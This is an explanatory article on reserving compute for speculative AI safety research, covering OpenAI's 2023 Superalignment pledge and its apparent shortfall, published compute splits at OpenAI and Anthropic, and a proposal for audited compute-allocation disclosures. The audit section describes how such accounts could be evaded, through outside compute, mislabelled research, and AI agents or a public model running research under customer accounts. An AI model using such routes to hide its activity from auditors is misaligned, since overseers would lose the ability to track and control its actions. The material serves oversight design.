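# Ring-fencing budgets and compute for speculative safety research inside AI companies

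## Why safety research without a product needs protection

Ring-fencing means reserving resources for one purpose so that managers cannot move them to another in the ordinary course of business. For example, a council that may spend parking fines only on roads has ring-fenced the money. In AI companies, the idea has been applied to safety research, and the resource most often at stake is compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, which companies measure in chip-hours or money spent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known pledge in 2023, committing 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. Other mechanisms include guaranteed research posts, separate budgets and duties on the board.

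Some safety research gets done without a protected budget or reserved compute. Before a company releases a chatbot, its staff test whether the model will help a user make a nerve agent, and they build filters to block such requests. The company can't launch until that work is done, so the people who want the launch will find chips for it.

Speculative safety research has no such sponsor. It studies how to control or understand future AI systems, has no expected product payoff, and may fail. Suppose a team wants to know whether people could use a weak model they trust to supervise a stronger one whose work they cannot check. The team trains pairs of models, has the weak one grade the strong one, and measures how many of the weak model's mistakes the strong one learns. The experiments may take months and may show that the method does not work, and no customer pays for the answer either way.

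Safety research can also improve a company's products, for example when it produces a better method of supervising models. Researchers use the term spillover for the extent to which safety research also makes models more capable. A company has a commercial reason to fund work with large spillover, so ring-fencing adds little there. When spillover is small or unknown, the case for funding rests on a harm that may be years away. The Indian Express, citing Reuters' review of a draft share prospectus, reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls the returns on its safety investments unclear. The newspaper also reports that safety research at Anthropic competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers.

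### Three claims on one pool of chips

A frontier company, meaning one that builds the most capable models, has three uses for its compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sets them out in an economic model. Customer inference is the running of finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research makes models more powerful, and takes in experiments and data generation as well as training. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. If x, s and i are the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and inference, then

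x + s + i = 1.

Each chip-hour can be used for only one thing, so giving a larger share of compute to safety research leaves less for capability research or customers. Gan assumes a starting allocation of 50 per cent to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Doubling the safety share to 10 per cent would then take either a ninth of the compute that serves customers or a tenth of the compute used for capability research.

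A company short of chips can buy more over a few years, but mostly not within a quarter, because companies order capacity long before they use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives the lead time as 12 to 18 months, and adds that Anthropic pays more per unit for the short-term capacity it rents when demand exceeds its orders. Money was not the obstacle. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June 2026, yet the company describes itself as consistently short of compute to meet customer demand.

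Anthropic also calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in its registration statement, which Gan quotes. A company files this document with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. "Fungible" means that the company can move chips freely between research, training and customers. This flexibility is good for engineering and business, but it also lets a manager move chips from a safety experiment to serve a surge of paying users simply by changing a schedule.

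Some of a company's compute is harder to reassign. Customers can reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that the developers may lack the operational control to turn that capacity over to research. Anthropic also warns investors that it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. These limits do little to help safety research, because a company that cannot pull chips back from a partner's cloud has to look for them in the compute it does control, which its researchers use.

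### What the published splits cover

Outsiders know only roughly how companies divide their compute. The best estimate for OpenAI in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's chips and spending. It used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years and so counted $2 billion. On that basis, training and research compute together came to about $5 billion of a total just under $7 billion, or nearly three quarters. Counting only the listed $1 billion would lower the share to 69 per cent, so the guess makes little difference. A larger weakness is that the figures for the last quarter of 2024 were still projections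 when OpenAI drew up the documents.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split of compute at roughly half research and development, half inference. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from leaked audited statements that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development that year and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, the accounting line for serving customers. Research and development makes up 64 per cent of that total. But these payments went to a single supplier and may include charges for things other than chips, so research and development's share of compute is best given as about half, possibly more.

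Anthropic's figures have been more reliable since it published its registration statement in October 2026. Gan calculates from the financial statements in it that at least 62 per cent of compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Epoch AI had earlier estimated this share at about 60 per cent for 2025, based on press reports of $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference.

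"Elsewhere" includes capability research, safety research, use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff, and free users. Tom's Hardware tried to exclude free users, who it estimates cost at most $640 million of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's research and development category is also mixed. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs that produced released models. All these figures are in dollars, which track chip-hours only loosely when companies rent different chips at different prices.

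None of these breakdowns lists safety research separately. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, according to The Indian Express, though the company said in a blog post that safety took 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one sample week of July 2026. The totals do not amount to protection either. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in one half-year went to uses other than serving paying customers, including free users and internal use, but that is only a record of past spending, and the company does not disclose how it decides the split.

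### Why the promise grows dearer

Reserving compute costs a company whatever that compute would have earned in another use. This is close to nothing when the company has few customers, but it can be many times what the company paid for the chips when customers are waiting for capacity.

A safety project that uses 1,000 chips for 30 days consumes 720,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI treats as the general price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip in the cloud, it costs $1.44 million. Anthropic took in about $1.14 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and about $6.80 in the first half of 2026. At those average rates, using the same chips to serve customers would have brought in about $1.6 million in the first period and nearly $10 million in the second. The revenue forgone by running the same experiment at the same cost therefore grew sixfold.

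This estimate is rough because it uses averages, and the last customer served is usually worth less than the average one. Gan assumes half as much when valuing customer services. Even at half, the chips would have earned more than three times their cost in 2026. The commercial value of capability research is also rising, since Anthropic tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

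Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that looks best when a promise is made no longer looks best when the promise falls due. An executive can sincerely pledge a fifth of the company's chips to safety research while those chips have few paying uses. Two years later, the same executive or a successor faces customers the company is turning away and a rival about to release a better model, while the safety team asks for a month of compute for an experiment that may show nothing. Each diversion of compute is easy to defend, so the promise can fail without anyone deciding to abandon it. The temptation to divert compute is strongest when the company is doing best.

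Commercial success could also help safety research. A successful company has more money to spend on it than a struggling start-up does, and may value its reputation for safety more once it has large business customers to lose. Both points have some force over several years, because a company can order chips with the safety share in mind. They have less force within any given quarter, when the stock of chips is fixed and every team wants more. Competition for chips could also ease. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed for roughly $800 billion of further capacity. If demand fell short of that, spare chips would make a compute promise easy to keep again, although cash for salaries might then be scarce.

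Revenue is the simplest public measure of the pressure to use chips for paying customers. It indicates how much computing those customers want, but not how any company responded to that pressure.

| Period | OpenAI | Kind of figure | Anthropic | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7bn | audited, leaked | about $0.4bn | worked out from company-stated growth |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | audited, leaked | about $4.6bn | company-stated, in its filing |
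| January–June 2026 | about $12bn | worked out from press reports of growth | $16.3bn | company-stated, in its filing |
| July–September 2026 | $10bn | unnamed source | about $17bn | company-stated |

OpenAI's leaked accounts go back only to 2024, so there is no audited public figure for 2023, the year of its compute pledge. Zitron published the 2024 and 2025 figures, and the Financial Times verified them. The
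latest quarterly figure comes from one unnamed person in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the figure for the half-year before it is calculated from that one using two reported growth rates. Anthropic's half-year revenue comes from its public filing, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports. The two companies' columns are hard to compare because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. The trend within each column is clear enough, and Anthropic took in nearly four times as much in three months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

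OpenAI is under pressure from its losses as well as its growth. According to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*, the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in a quarter when it took in $10 billion. Losses that large give a company a reason to sell chip time whether or not it is succeeding.

### Four questions for any mechanism

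A promise meant to hold under such conditions has to be specific about the following questions, and the answers account for most of the differences between mechanisms.

1. What does the company reserve? Chip-hours, dollars and research posts are different goods. A fixed sum of money buys fewer chips when rental prices rise, and a guaranteed post is of little use to a researcher who cannot get an experiment onto the machines. The answer also has to settle which work counts as safety research, which spillover makes hard.

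2. Against what total does it measure the reserve? Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A tenth of the first stock is about 0.6 per cent of the second. A percentage therefore commits a company to very little until it names the total (all compute, or research compute only) and the period.

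3. Who may release it? Some power of release is sensible, since a company may face a security emergency or a safety project may collapse. If the manager who runs the product can use that power, the reserve is an ordinary budget line. If only the board or an outsider can, a diversion at least requires someone to ask for it and give a reason.

4. What follows a breach? In Gan's model a regulator can observe how the company uses its compute and can enforce the allocation, so breaches do not arise. In an actual company somebody first has to notice that the chips went elsewhere, and that person then needs the standing to object and some penalty to invoke.

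## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its compute

OpenAI made its pledge on 5 July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team and set a goal of learning within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier talked of endowing a prize but came to favour an in-house team in the spring of 2023, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Almost all the evidence about how much compute the team received comes from people who worked on it or close to it, most of them anonymous.

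### What the wording left open

OpenAI made the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening lines, it said that it was starting a new team and dedicating a fifth of its compute "to this effort". Further down, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, its term for AI far more capable than people.

OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so chips it bought later would not increase the amount promised. But OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured, or whether "secured" included capacity it had contracted for but not yet received. Since AI companies order capacity a year or more ahead, the total including contracted capacity could be several times the total for chips already running.

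It is also unclear who would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing methods to deploying them. Some of the compute could therefore go to other teams, and OpenAI did not say how much. It also set no yearly schedule, named nobody to track the compute or approve diverting it, and specified no consequence for breaking the promise.

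Most people who repeated the promise simplified it. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a post in which Leike wrote, "20% of compute is not a small amount", leaving out the limit to compute already secured. The South China Morning Post described a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the four years sound like part of how the total is defined. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, later wrote of 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources, all for the team. That is a much larger promise than the one OpenAI published, because the amount would grow with the company.

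### The readings in numbers

Suppose that OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could deliver 100 units of computing a year. If the company promised a fifth of those chips, the researchers would receive 20 units a year, or 80 over four years. If it promised a fifth of one year's computing, to be used over four years, they would receive 20 units in total. OpenAI could provide 5 units each year, or 1, 1 and 2 units in the first three years and 16 in the last.

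*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. The team did not know whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

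The gap between the readings widens as OpenAI's compute grows. Suppose its capacity starts at 100 units and triples every year (Epoch AI's estimates for the two years to the end of 2025 imply that it roughly quadrupled). A fixed 20 units would be 20 per cent of the total in the first year, 6.7 per cent in the second, 2.2 per cent in the third and 0.7 per cent in the fourth. If the pledge meant a fifth of whatever OpenAI owned at the time, it would come to 540 units in the fourth year.

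| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Would 1–2 units in year 1 breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | Yes |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| A fifth of one year's computing, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| A fifth of one year's computing, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 | No |
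| *OpenAI's whole capacity* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | *4,000* | |

The promised total therefore ranges from 20 to 800 units, or from 0.5 to 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing over the four years, depending on how the promise is interpreted. The published wording rules out only the interpretation that gives 800 units.

In passages that thezvi reproduces, The New Yorker describes the promised compute as potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Renting a fifth of the 103,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counts for the end of 2023, at $2 an hour each, would cost about $360 million for one year and $1.4 billion for four. The valuation therefore weakly suggests that people had in mind a fifth of the chips in every year rather than a fifth of one year's computing. The match is loose because the chip count dates from six months after the pledge and rental prices vary.

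### How the team obtained its compute

Kahn's sources said the team's compute came out of OpenAI's regular budget. The company reassessed that budget every quarter, so the researchers had to win their share again each time. A ring-fence would have required OpenAI to set the team's chips aside before its managers divided up the rest.

Between budget rounds, researchers at OpenAI could ask for flex compute, extra capacity for new projects. According to the same sources, senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for it. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals. Others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

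Quarterly budgets and flex requests are sensible for a research company, because managers want to move chips when experiments fail or unexpectedly succeed. But a four-year promise has no effect on such a system until somebody converts it into a quarterly number. A promise of 20 units a year would have become a budget line of 5 units a quarter, and a promise of 5 a year would have become 1.25. Then a refused flex request would have been unremarkable, because the team would already have had its promised share. Because there was no such line, the researchers couldn't show that any particular refusal broke the pledge.

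The managers who refused the requests were also responsible for competing uses of the same chips. McGrew oversaw research, which included building more capable models. OpenAI's ordinary chain of command decided whether to release the reserve, so the pledge was never a ring-fence by the definition used here.

### How much the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or the shares they had earned. They agreed that the team never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn cites no budget document, and people on the losing side of an internal dispute may remember it as worse than it was. But Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name a few days earlier, when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several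 months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He did not say how much compute the team received or mention the 20 per cent promise.

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. As thezvi quotes it, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The newsletter Tech Brew gives the same figure, but it and thezvi are both repeating the New Yorker, so they don't corroborate each other. Some of the New Yorker's four sources may also have been among Kahn's six.

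The figure of 1 to 2 per cent can't be compared with the pledge without a date and a total, and the relayed passages give neither. If it refers to OpenAI's compute in the summer of 2023, the team received 1 to 2 of the 100 units. If it refers to the following spring, the total would have grown to about 260 units a year on the tripling assumption, and the team's share would be roughly 3 to 5 units. Even 5 units is only a quarter of what a promise of 20 units a year required. OpenAI would have kept a promise of 5 units a year only at the very end, and only if the true share was 2 per cent.

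The back-loaded schedule is the exception, since it requires only 1 unit in the first year and the team received at least that. The Fortune headline's claim that OpenAI "never delivered" is therefore too strong as a statement about the pledge, because ten months into a four-year promise, OpenAI was in breach only if some of the compute was already due. The claim is fair as a statement about what the team had been led to expect.

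The age of the hardware matters because a share of chips can overstate a share of processing. If the old chips worked at a third of the speed of the others, 2 per cent of the chips would supply about 0.7 per cent of the processing. But the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, which would soon be old, so OpenAI could have met its literal terms by giving the team enough of that same cluster.

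Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, could have made the budgets public. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman of betraying the non-profit they had founded together. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". He was well placed to say how much compute the team had received, but WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports nothing from him on the 20 per cent.

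Tasha McCauley, a director until the end of 2023, testified that the directors lacked confidence that they had the information to make informed decisions, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. She was speaking of the board's work in general, but a board in that position would have struggled to notice that one team's compute had fallen short, which bears on whether anyone above the managers could have enforced the pledge. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn to profit, so their dismissal doesn't resolve any question about the compute.

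### What OpenAI later said it had promised

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to research on AI safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating instead. The senators left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date" and referred to AI safety as a whole rather than the alignment of superintelligence.

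Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he said OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Kwon described it as a commitment of at least 20 per cent of the computing resources OpenAI had secured, and wrote that it had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not just to one team. In his answer on the pledge, he did not say how much compute had been used so far.

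Kwon was right that the pledge extended beyond one team, since OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. His answer is weaker on what the compute was for. OpenAI committed it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and in the same announcement described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. Filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT is safety work, but hardly the work that the pledge described. Other teams may also have spent compute on superintelligence alignment, in which case the Superalignment team's 1 to 2 per cent would understate the total, but OpenAI has not said how much they spent.

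How easily OpenAI can claim to have kept its promise depends on the purpose of the work it counts. At the Musk trial, Zico Kolter, the director who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, listed groups working on guardrails, evaluations, preparedness for dangerous capabilities, alignment, model policy and investigations. Field (2026) reports that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. Much of this is pre-launch work that OpenAI would pay for without any pledge.

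Monitoring can use even more compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for new monitoring that it announced in August 2026. This figure, which is unrelated to the 20 per cent pledged in 2023, is measured against the work being monitored. A job that needs 100 units of compute uses 120 with monitoring, so monitoring takes up a sixth of the total. If OpenAI monitored only a tenth of its computing in this way, and had the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, the monitoring alone would occupy about 28,000 of them. That is more than a fifth of everything OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Under Kwon's reading, OpenAI could therefore meet the pledge through monitoring, without running any speculative experiments.

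Growth has also made the original promise small relative to OpenAI's computing capacity. A fifth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2023, used for one year, could do about as much computing as all its chips at the end of 2025 could do in four and a half days. Using that fifth for all four years would equal less than 18 days. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver the whole amount on time, though the team it had described as its chief bet no longer exists.

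### Why the team received so little

The most charitable explanation is that the team couldn't yet have used more. It had about 25 members when it closed, and a fifth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2023 would have been more than 800 per member. A small first-year allocation would also be reasonable under OpenAI's research plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at the work as a person, and only then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale it up.

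The team's repeated requests for more compute, which were refused, suggest that it could have used more. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. If OpenAI had been planning a gradual increase, it could also have given Leike a schedule, but according to Kahn's source it never did.

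Leike blamed commercial priorities, writing in posts that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI reserved its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. But the team probably competed for chips mainly with colleagues building the next models, rather than with paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that training and research took nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Commercial motives could still have influenced how OpenAI allocated those chips, since the new models would become products.

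At the trial, OpenAI's side presented commerce as the source of the compute. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, was asked under cross-examination whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. Sutskever made a similar point when he told the judge that without funding "there is no big computer". This is a good argument for having products, but it doesn't explain why the safety team's share of the resulting compute was so small. The pledge also represented a rapidly shrinking share of OpenAI's compute. In its second year, 20 units would have been 6.7 per cent of all compute on the tripling assumption, or about 9 per cent of the part that went to training and research. Revenue pressure might explain giving half of the pledged amount, but it is less convincing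 as the whole reason for giving a tenth or less.

Altman and Brockman may also have lost faith in this kind of research. After Leike resigned, they described an approach based on rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing the models then in development than on theoretical work for future ones. Altman and Brockman wrote this after the team had closed, so it may be a justification they found later. If they already held this view in 2023, the refusals would have seemed to them like good management. A pledge that covers speculative research is meant to protect the work even if managers come to think it is a poor use of chips.

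Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute worsened after the board crisis of November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, and a staff revolt brought him back within days. Leike's complaint in May 2024 about "the past few months" fits that timing. A simpler explanation for the last few weeks is that OpenAI had begun folding the team's work into its other research "weeks ago", as it told Axios (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

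One source said that the shortages had troubled the team from the beginning. This conflicts less with the other accounts than it seems to, because the five were describing a change for the worse, and all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team had never been near 20 per cent, even in the four months before the crisis. Murati's reported answer to Leike's complaint also suggests an early failure. According to the New Yorker's account in thezvi, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike himself called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", and a promise that helps to keep researchers starts to benefit the company as soon as it is announced.

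If the shortage did start at the beginning, the pledge did not fail as time inconsistency predicts, with a company keeping its promise at first and dropping it later. OpenAI seems never to have kept this one, at least for the team, so commercial success can't have led it to stop. More likely, OpenAI announced a percentage before anyone had turned it into a budget.

That would also explain why Sutskever's absence mattered so much. He never returned to work after the crisis, and Kahn's sources said that he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. A team with a fixed budget line can keep its compute after losing its sponsor, but this team had to bargain every quarter. However, the team was already far below 20 per cent while Sutskever was in his post from July to November 2023, so his departure could explain a later decline but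 not the low starting point. The team lost him in the same week that the board was defeated, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. OpenAI's quarterly allocations from July 2023 to May 2024 would show how much compute the team had before November and how far it fell afterwards.

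## Counting and auditing a safety share

OpenAI's quarterly allocations could settle the argument about the Superalignment team only if both sides interpreted them the same way. Before anyone can check a safety share, the company has to define the total it divides by, the period, the unit for adding up different chips, and the work it counts as safety. Each of these choices can change the percentage even if the allocation of chips stays the same.

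Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make the choices in public. They write for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI. Their proposal aims to slow AI development by capping capability research, and it produces a figure for safety as a by-product. They illustrate the proposal with an invented company that might publish the following split.

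| Use of compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

### One allocation, several percentages

If all of the "other research" is safety research, safety takes 4 per cent of all compute, 4.3 per cent of the compute in use (leaving out idle chips), and 5.9 per cent of research compute. If the company also counts its safeguard classifiers as safety, the share is 8 per cent of all compute, or 11 per cent of research and classifiers together. The company could honestly publish any of these figures, as long as it said what total the share was taken from. Only the 11 per cent figure would meet a promise to give safety "at least 10 per cent".

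The period over which the share is measured matters because research compute comes in bursts. If a company's total compute stays constant and it gives safety 1 per cent for eleven months and 37 per cent in December, the average for the year is 4 per cent. But its safety researchers couldn't have run a large experiment for most of the year.

Adding up chips is hard because companies run several generations at once. Suppose a company has 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones, and gives safety researchers 8,000 of the old ones. By number of chips, the safety share is 4 per cent. If each new chip does the work of two old ones, the share is 2.7 per cent, and if it does the work of three, 2 per cent. The right ratio depends on the job, since a new chip may be far faster at training but only somewhat faster at other tasks. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into a common unit, such as the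 hours an Nvidia H100 would need, and have the company publish its conversion ratios so that outsiders can redo the calculation.

### From a log of jobs to a published figure

The company first records every job it runs, and the chip-hours each job used, in a database. The entry for a research job lists its owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. One of Dean and Larsen's sample entries is for a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and it lists a training script and a web dataset. For customer inference, the company records the account key, the model, the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and whether the traffic feeds into training. Entries for staff use of the company's own models are similar, and the entry for each monitoring job links to the work it monitors.

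The log entry for each research job also links to the agent that started it and to any jobs and AI agents it started. Once AI systems launch experiments on their own, an agent working for a safety team could start a long chain of training jobs. Without these links, nobody reading the log could tell which project the jobs came from.

The log is designed to omit transcripts for customers who have an agreement that the company won't keep their data. It would still record the number of tokens, so an auditor could see how much compute the traffic used but not what the model did with it. That makes such accounts an obvious place to hide research.

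After converting the chip-hours, the company uses AI classification and human judgement to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Capability research includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of data, the training of more capable models, and any internal use of models to support these. The log records each job's code and datasets but not its purpose. A script that tests a model on hard programming problems could belong to a safety team looking for dangerous abilities or to a product team tracking progress, and the two entries might look identical.

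The company then estimates how much of its compute was idle, which covers spare machines kept ready, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. A company that owns 100 units of compute and logs 93 has to account for the other 7, so it can't inflate its safety share by leaving chips out of the total.

Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish the result every two weeks, with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. They want the company to publish where misreporting is punished. The company would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties.

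Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see is split as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Gan, citing earlier research, notes that outsiders can detect and count compute and that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. An auditor could therefore check the customer share with some confidence but would still have to trust the company's account of which research was safety research.

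Even without an outside auditor, the log would give a safety team the agreed figures that the Superalignment researchers lacked. Dean and Larsen also expect that a duty to disclose would prompt companies to check their own disclosures, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not publishing anything false.

### Two ways round the audit

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is strong enough to verify a slowdown. A cap on capability research would give companies a reason to cheat that purely informative disclosure does not. They worry most that companies will use outside compute or mislabel capability research, because neither requires anyone to tell an outright lie.

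The outside compute might be a partner's chips or another company's model. A developer could pay for access to a rival's system and have it do research that never appears in the developer's own log. Lifland also describes the reverse, in which a company's publicly available model does research under what looks like a customer account and the results go back to the company.

A company can mislabel research without involving a second company. A team that wants chips for a training method can describe the project as work on reliability, and may partly believe it. If the company has promised both to limit capability research and to protect safety research, this relabelling helps it appear to meet both promises. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in their reports that they engage in neither practice. A company that engaged in either would then at least have made a false statement,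 where before it could have said nothing. Dean and Larsen also accept that executives may deceive the auditor, or that staff may do so without the executives knowing.

### Whether an audit could confirm 4 per cent

Dean and Larsen argue that, with stronger auditing, companies and auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent "even under significant adversarial pressure". This is their estimate of what is achievable, not the result of a trial. In their summary of the auditing measures, they do not state what the 6 per cent is a percentage of, and when the safety share is small, that determines whether the audit is of any use.

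| If the 6 per cent is a percentage of ... | Possible error | True share behind a reported 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| the reported safety share | 0.24 points | 3.8 to 4.2% |
| capability research | 3.8 points | 0.2 to 7.8% |
| all compute | 6 points | 0 to 10% |
| all compute, and consists only of hidden chips | 6 units added to the total | 3.8 to 4% |

The third row is probably closest to what they mean, because their main concern is a cap on capability research, which *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines as a percentage of compute. An error of 6 percentage points is tolerable when capability research takes 64 per cent of the total. It is a serious weakness under the 15 per cent cap that Dean and Larsen also discuss, since the true figure could be 21 per cent. It makes an audit of a 4 per cent safety share useless, because a company could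 pass while doing no safety research.

The last row is less discouraging. Chips hidden from the auditor enlarge the true total, but if they amount to 6 per cent of the declared compute, a safety share of 4 per cent falls only to 3.8 per cent. Hidden chips could make a cap on capability research ineffective, but they change a safety share only slightly, and the main danger to it is mislabelled projects.

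That suggests a narrower audit, one that confirms a minimum for safety instead of enforcing a cap on capability research. To enforce a cap, the auditor must verify every job in the log, since any of them could be disguised capability research. Confirming a minimum requires only a reliable total and proof of the jobs the company claims as safety work, which the company has a strong incentive to provide. If it mistakenly files some safety work under capability research, the true safety share is higher than reported, and nobody relying on the minimum is worse off.

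Dean and Larsen's random sample of 30 projects would already do part of this job. If a tenth of the compute in the "other research" category really went to capability work, 30 independent draws would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be only 45 per cent, but deception on that scale would not matter much.

An auditor could also use the sample to estimate how much of the category is safety research. If 15 of the 30 projects qualified, the best estimate would be half of the 4 per cent, or 2 per cent of all compute, with a margin of about 0.7 points either way. A year of fortnightly samples would narrow the margin to less than 0.2 points, provided the mix of projects stayed much the same. The auditor could therefore confirm a share of a few per cent, even if there were a larger error elsewhere in the accounts.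 The estimate depends on honest project descriptions, so somebody independent has to open a few of the jobs and compare the code with the description.

The procedure is new. Larsen and Dean (2026) say in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

### Anthropic's sample week

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own safety share for one sample week in July. Safety took 6 per cent of research and development compute that week, and 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research, in which AI systems do much of the work.

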